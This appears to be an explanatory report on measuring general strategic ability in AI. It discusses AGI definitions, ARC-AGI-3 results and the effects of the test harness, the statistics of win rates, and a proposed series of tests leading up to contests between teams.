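A system that wins one contest may have learned only that contest, as OpenAI Five and AlphaStar did. To show general strategic ability, it would have to beat capable opponents in contests it had never practised. Nobody appears to have published a test of this, though several tests cover parts of it.

### What "general" should mean

*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, defines AGI as the intelligence of a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can. This definition is hard to test, partly because very few people are equally good at everything. A superb negotiator may be a poor chess player. More precise definitions exist, but they lead to different conclusions about a system that has won a strategic contest.

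The AI researcher François Chollet proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than its skill at any one task. He later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of this ability. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By this standard, a victory is little evidence of intelligence unless we know how much practice it took. A system that read the rules of a new game and beat strong players the same day would have shown far more intelligence than OpenAI Five did, even if it won by less.

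*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) compares an AI system with a well-educated adult on ten abilities, such as knowledge, reasoning and long-term memory, each worth up to 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Strategy isn't one of the ten abilities, so winning a contest wouldn't directly raise a system's score. A model with no long-term memory could win if the software running it kept notes for it. Even a full score wouldn't guarantee a win, because a system takes the tests alone, with nobody trying to mislead it.

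Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues argued in a 2026 comment in *Nature* that AGI already exists. They think general intelligence requires broad and fairly deep ability but not perfection, which no person has. On this view, a model could count as AGI and still lose every game of Diplomacy against experts, as most people would. Winning would be further evidence of depth in one area, but not of breadth.

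Chollet's standard is the most useful of the three for strategy, because organisations and states rarely get to practise the contests that matter most to them. But it needs to account for opponents, since how well a strategy works depends on them. A system could reasonably be said to have general strategic ability if it wins more than its share of contests that are new to it, against capable opponents with as much practice as it has had.

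### Earlier tests with unfamiliar games

Researchers have long tried to build programs that aren't tied to one game. In general game playing, an agent receives the rules of a new game when play begins and must work out a strategy from them, as *Scalable Board Expansion within a General Game System* (2026) explains. This tests planning under new rules but not the ability to discover them.

DeepMind's XLand project went further in 2021, training agents in a simulated 3D world where the terrain, objects and goals kept changing, and where some games included other players. In games they hadn't trained on, the agents often moved objects around until something worked. But the training worlds contained no inescapable places, and when a test included a chasm, the agents fell in and couldn't get out.

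In another XLand test, an agent had to get a second player onto a particular floor. The second player's only goal was to be near the agent, so the agent could have led it there. But the agent never tested how the other player would respond, and it failed. The task is about the simplest case of influencing someone else's choices, which negotiators do constantly.

In 2023, DeepMind reported that a successor, the Adaptive Agent, could learn hidden rules within a few short attempts, about as quickly as people. This was good early evidence that practice on varied tasks can produce fast learning. However, the same generator produced both the practice tasks and the new tasks, so they had the same physics and similar objects.

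### ARC-AGI-3, from under 1% to 100%

The ARC Prize Foundation tried to remove that advantage with ARC-AGI-3, which it launched in March 2026. Its developers made 135 small games by hand and kept 110 of them secret. To check that two games were different enough, they compared the length of a single program that solved both with the length of two separate programs. If the single program was at least 50% shorter, the games were probably too similar.

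Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, a player can press keys, click on cells or undo a move. Nobody explains what these actions do or how to win, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The player has to explore, build a world model, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reactions don't help.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the agent takes *a*, its score for the level is

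(h / a)²

with a limited bonus for beating the baseline. An agent that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 therefore scores 25%. The test stops an agent at five times the human number, so the lowest score for a completed level is 4%. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one-fifteenth of the marks and the last is worth five-fifteenths. A model that completed only the first level of every game, at the human baseline, would score 6.7%.

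The leading models did much worse than that at launch, scoring from 0.1% to 0.5%. Gregory Kamradt, the foundation's president, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that part of the problem was that models often mistook the game for a familiar one, such as Pac-Man, and couldn't correct the mistake. Lukas Donkers, one of the game developers, predicted in the same article that only a system built on "a completely new paradigm" would master the benchmark. He did not expect a big AI laboratory to do it by spending more on computing.

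OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came within a fraction of a point of a perfect score by September.

| Month (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI measured the 38.3% itself, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The November results come from an ARC Prize announcement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard harness. Mowshowitz's earlier post, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, gives Fable's score as 79%, while Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives 81.2%.

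### Why the harness changes the score

The standard harness lets a model carry only its own written notes from one move to the next. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the older parts of a long game. These additions changed GPT-6.2 Astra's score by 30 points.

People keep their thoughts between moves, so the adapted harness is arguably closer to the conditions of the human testers. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that every customer can use but rejects harnesses that developers build for the benchmark. The standard harness has the advantage of treating every company's models alike.

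The standard harness may partly measure note-taking. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 35.2% with its reasoning setting at "none" but only 17.5% at "low". Perhaps it did more of its thinking in the notes when it had no hidden reasoning to lose. Luck may also have contributed, because each score comes from a single run.

A harness built for particular games can make results much more misleading. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a game in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a specially engineered harness. In another game, it scored 0% both with and without the harness, which had supplied a strategy that suited only the first game. In a strategic contest, a developer could similarly write good advice about alliances into the harness, and the results would then overstate the model's own strategic ability.

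### What the perfect score establishes

GPT-6 Astra needed little experience in these games. With the adapted harness, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is the median among only those people who completed the level. By Chollet's measure, this is much stronger evidence of general ability than winning at Dota 2 after thousands of years of practice.

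The claim that humans can solve all the games means that some people finished each one, but a typical person might not have finished all 135. The foundation tested each game on ten members of the public and accepted it if at least two of them finished every level. Many games had six or more successful players.

Practice on similar puzzles may also explain some of the improvement, because the format has been public since March. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a check using Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Claude Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 worked out the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on a particular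 genre. The same check on GPT-6.2 Astra would help show how far its perfect score carries over to other puzzles.

The secret games could also leak, because the leading models play 55 of them through their companies' own servers. ARC Prize requires the companies not to retain the data, but acknowledges that some could leak over time. A change in the gap between scores on public and secret games would be one warning sign. However, ARC Prize describes the public games as easier than the secret ones in its paper and as harder in its testing policy, so it is unclear what gap to expect.

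The foundation doesn't consider a perfect score proof of AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The games have fixed goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result.

The biggest omission in these games as tests of strategy is that they have no rival groups. The closest things to an opponent are the guards and moving patrols in a maze-like game called tu93. In a separate experiment, GPT-6 Astra could run its own code. It wrote one program to solve the maze, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols, then checked its predictions against what it saw. This works because the patrols follow a rule. A human guard who noticed that someone was predicting the patrols would change them, and relying on the program would then hurt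 the player. Players also have no teammates to coordinate with and no promises to judge, and in some games they can undo a mistake.

### Togelius's challenge

Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, argued with colleagues in 2026 that AI still couldn't handle a video game it had never seen. NYU's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* summarises the argument. Reinforcement learning produces programs that play well only the exact game they trained on, and changing the colours on the screen can be enough to make them fail. Planning programs need a fast and accurate simulation, which most modern games can't provide. Language models do badly at unfamiliar games, and their successes at familiar ones often depend on a software harness built for that game.

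Togelius and colleagues proposed a standard similar to Chollet's. An AI should learn a game it has never seen in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours, without practising in a huge number of simulations. They considered this far beyond current systems.

The part of the argument about language models is much less convincing now. GPT-6.2 Astra mastered 55 unfamiliar games with a harness that wasn't specific to any of them. But people can finish most ARC-AGI-3 games in a few minutes, and the designers aimed for at most about 20 minutes. A full-length video game that takes 30 hours is 90 times as long as that. It may also require quick reactions, and a player may have to remember something from the first hour in the twentieth.

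AI agents have finished long games too, including Minecraft and NetHack. However, people have written many guides to both, so neither game was new to the models in the sense Togelius and colleagues meant. A fair test would use a game released after the model's training ended and give the model no access to guides or videos.

Togelius and colleagues made an exception for programming, which they see as a kind of game with clear rules and quick feedback. They thought AI had mastered it through extensive training and remained limited elsewhere. *Compiled Agency* casts some doubt on that limit, because skill at programming carried over to strategy games when agents could run many practice matches. But the programs had trouble with a second opponent, which supports the more general warning that small changes can reveal how narrow a skill is.

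### Counting wins fairly

A win rate means little unless we know what an average player would achieve. If *n* equally good sides compete and exactly one wins, each should win 1/n of the time. This fair share is 50% with two sides, 25% with four and about 14% with seven. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 44.6% in the four-player game *Cooperate to Compete* was a good result because it was well above 25%, but it would be a losing record in a two-player game.

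The formula for group contests, X / (X + Y), offers a rough way to compare games of different sizes. If a player is *s* times as strong as each of its rivals, its chance of winning is

s / (s + n − 1)

A result of 44.6% with four players gives an *s* of about 2.4. A player 2.4 times as strong as a single rival would win about 71% of two-player games. Cicero's 25.8% of the points among seven players gives an *s* of about 2.1, equivalent to winning 68% of two-player games. These figures are approximate because weaker players in a game of alliances can combine against the leader, so an excellent player could win less than its fair share.

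Neither number shows how good the rivals were, and ratings have the same limitation. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues rated language models at chess by having each pair play 40 games. They set the lowest Elo rating to 0, which put Gemini 3 Pro at 1,325 and OpenAI's o3 at 1,009. On the usual Elo scale, a player who is *d* points ahead should win a share of the points equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

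Gemini's 316-point lead thus predicts a score of 86% against o3. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave that prediction unchanged, so we can't tell from Gemini's rating of 1,325 how it would do against a human club player. To estimate this, the researchers also had the models play a chess program set to several known levels. A newly invented contest has no such program, so human players would have to serve as the fixed standard.

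Skill is also hard to measure in team games, because an agent may win thanks to a lucky role or a good partner. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used about 31,000 games of Werewolf to estimate how much each model contributed in each role. A few dozen games couldn't separate a model's contribution from the effects of its role and partners.

Small samples are a problem even for simple win rates. The agents in CivBench won three of 23 games, or 13%. A standard formula gives the range of true win rates that are compatible with such a result:

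(p + z²/2N ± z√(p(1 − p)/N + z²/4N²)) / (1 + z²/N)

Here *p* is the observed win rate, *N* is the number of games and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* at 0.13 and *N* at 23, the result is 0.18 ± 0.14, or about 5% to 32%, so the agents could have been nearly hopeless or fairly competent. Even this wide range depends on treating all 23 games as equivalent, although they involved four models and two maps.

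A larger test can still be too small to separate close competitors. The 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition uses 55 secret games. The runner-up finished 1.40 points behind the winner, according to its press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. One complete game is worth 1.8 points, so a single game could have reversed the order.

The number of games should depend on the difference in win rate researchers want to detect. If a system's true win rate in four-sided contests is 35%, they need about 160 games to have an 80% chance of showing that it exceeds the fair share of 25%.

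### A proposed sequence of tests

The table sets out six tests that progress from maze learning to strategic contests between groups. The sequence is this report's own proposal, and no organisation has adopted it. In every test, the developers finish the model before the task is revealed, and all systems use the same harness. Human opponents get as much practice as the AI.

| Test | Pass criterion | Status in early December 2026 |
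|---|---|---|
| An unfamiliar labyrinth, from the inside | After 20 rewards, takes the direct route on most trips, with no map or coordinates | No evidence yet; the agents in the 2025 comparison earned nothing without coordinates |
| Short games with unknown rules | Matches the human baseline for actions on secret games | Models pass with an adapted harness (100%) but not with the standard one (up to 81.2%) |
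| A new full-length video game | Reaches a skilled player's level within 50 hours, without guides | No evidence yet; the long games that AI has finished were famous ones |
| A new two-sided game | Wins at least 115 of 200 games against experienced players of similar games | No evidence yet; specialist programs have beaten experts only at games they practised heavily |
| A new game of alliances | Wins at least 63 of 200 games, each against three experienced people | Partial evidence; Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well as beginners, mostly against AI opponents |
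| New contests between groups | Wins at least 63 of 200 games, each against three expert human teams | Nobody appears to have tried it |

A side only as good as its opponents would rarely reach the thresholds by luck. It would have about a 2% chance of winning 115 or more of 200 two-sided games, and about the same chance of winning 63 or more of 200 four-sided games, where an equal share is 50. A system with a true win rate of 35% would pass the four-sided tests about 87% of the time.

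The table includes the labyrinth because it is the only test of whether an agent can learn a place from its own movements. Passing it may not be necessary for passing the other tests. A system might fail in the labyrinth and still win the contests between groups, which would be strong evidence against the view that animal-level learning has to come first.

For the final test, designers could invent 20 contests and run ten games of each. In one contest, four shipping companies might compete for ports. Every company would have a planner, a negotiator, a treasurer and a scout, each with different information. The treasurer might earn a bonus for unspent money, even when the company needed to spend it. This would give teammates a reason to disagree, unlike the five copies in OpenAI Five. Halfway through the game, a new law might ban exclusive deals, and any team relying on them would need a new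 plan.

Each team would get the rulebook a day early and play two practice games. Because the contest would be newly invented, it would have no experts, so the organisers would recruit Diplomacy champions, professional negotiators and others who had done well in related contests. They should also choose teams that have worked together before. Otherwise an AI team might win only because its opponents were strangers to each other, as most of the people in the Capture the Flag tournament were.

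Teams would communicate in writing, under the same time limits, without knowing which rival was the AI. This would make it harder for three human teams to unite against it just because it was a machine. The human players should also be able to keep notes between games so that they can learn their rivals' habits, as the Capture the Flag testers did. This would help expose weak strategies that work only until opponents understand them.

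Running all this would be expensive but possible. If each game took five hours and involved three human teams of four, 200 games would take 12,000 person-hours. At $100 an hour, that comes to $1.2 million, less than the $2 million in prizes that Donkers described for ARC-AGI-3. Inventing the contests might be harder, since Kamradt had to hire eleven developers to make much simpler games. The designers would also need new contests for each generation of models.

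A cheaper version could use AI opponents for most of the games and human teams for the rest. The results against AI would show which models were worth testing against human teams, but they couldn't replace those tests. Models that accept most offers are easy to exploit, so a system could earn an excellent record against them without learning to bargain with opponents who refuse.

Faisal reports that the ARC Prize Foundation aims to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas rather than applying known ones. Inventiveness would help in a contest where a rival can introduce a new weapon or kind of treaty, but the announced plan has no mention of rivals or teams.
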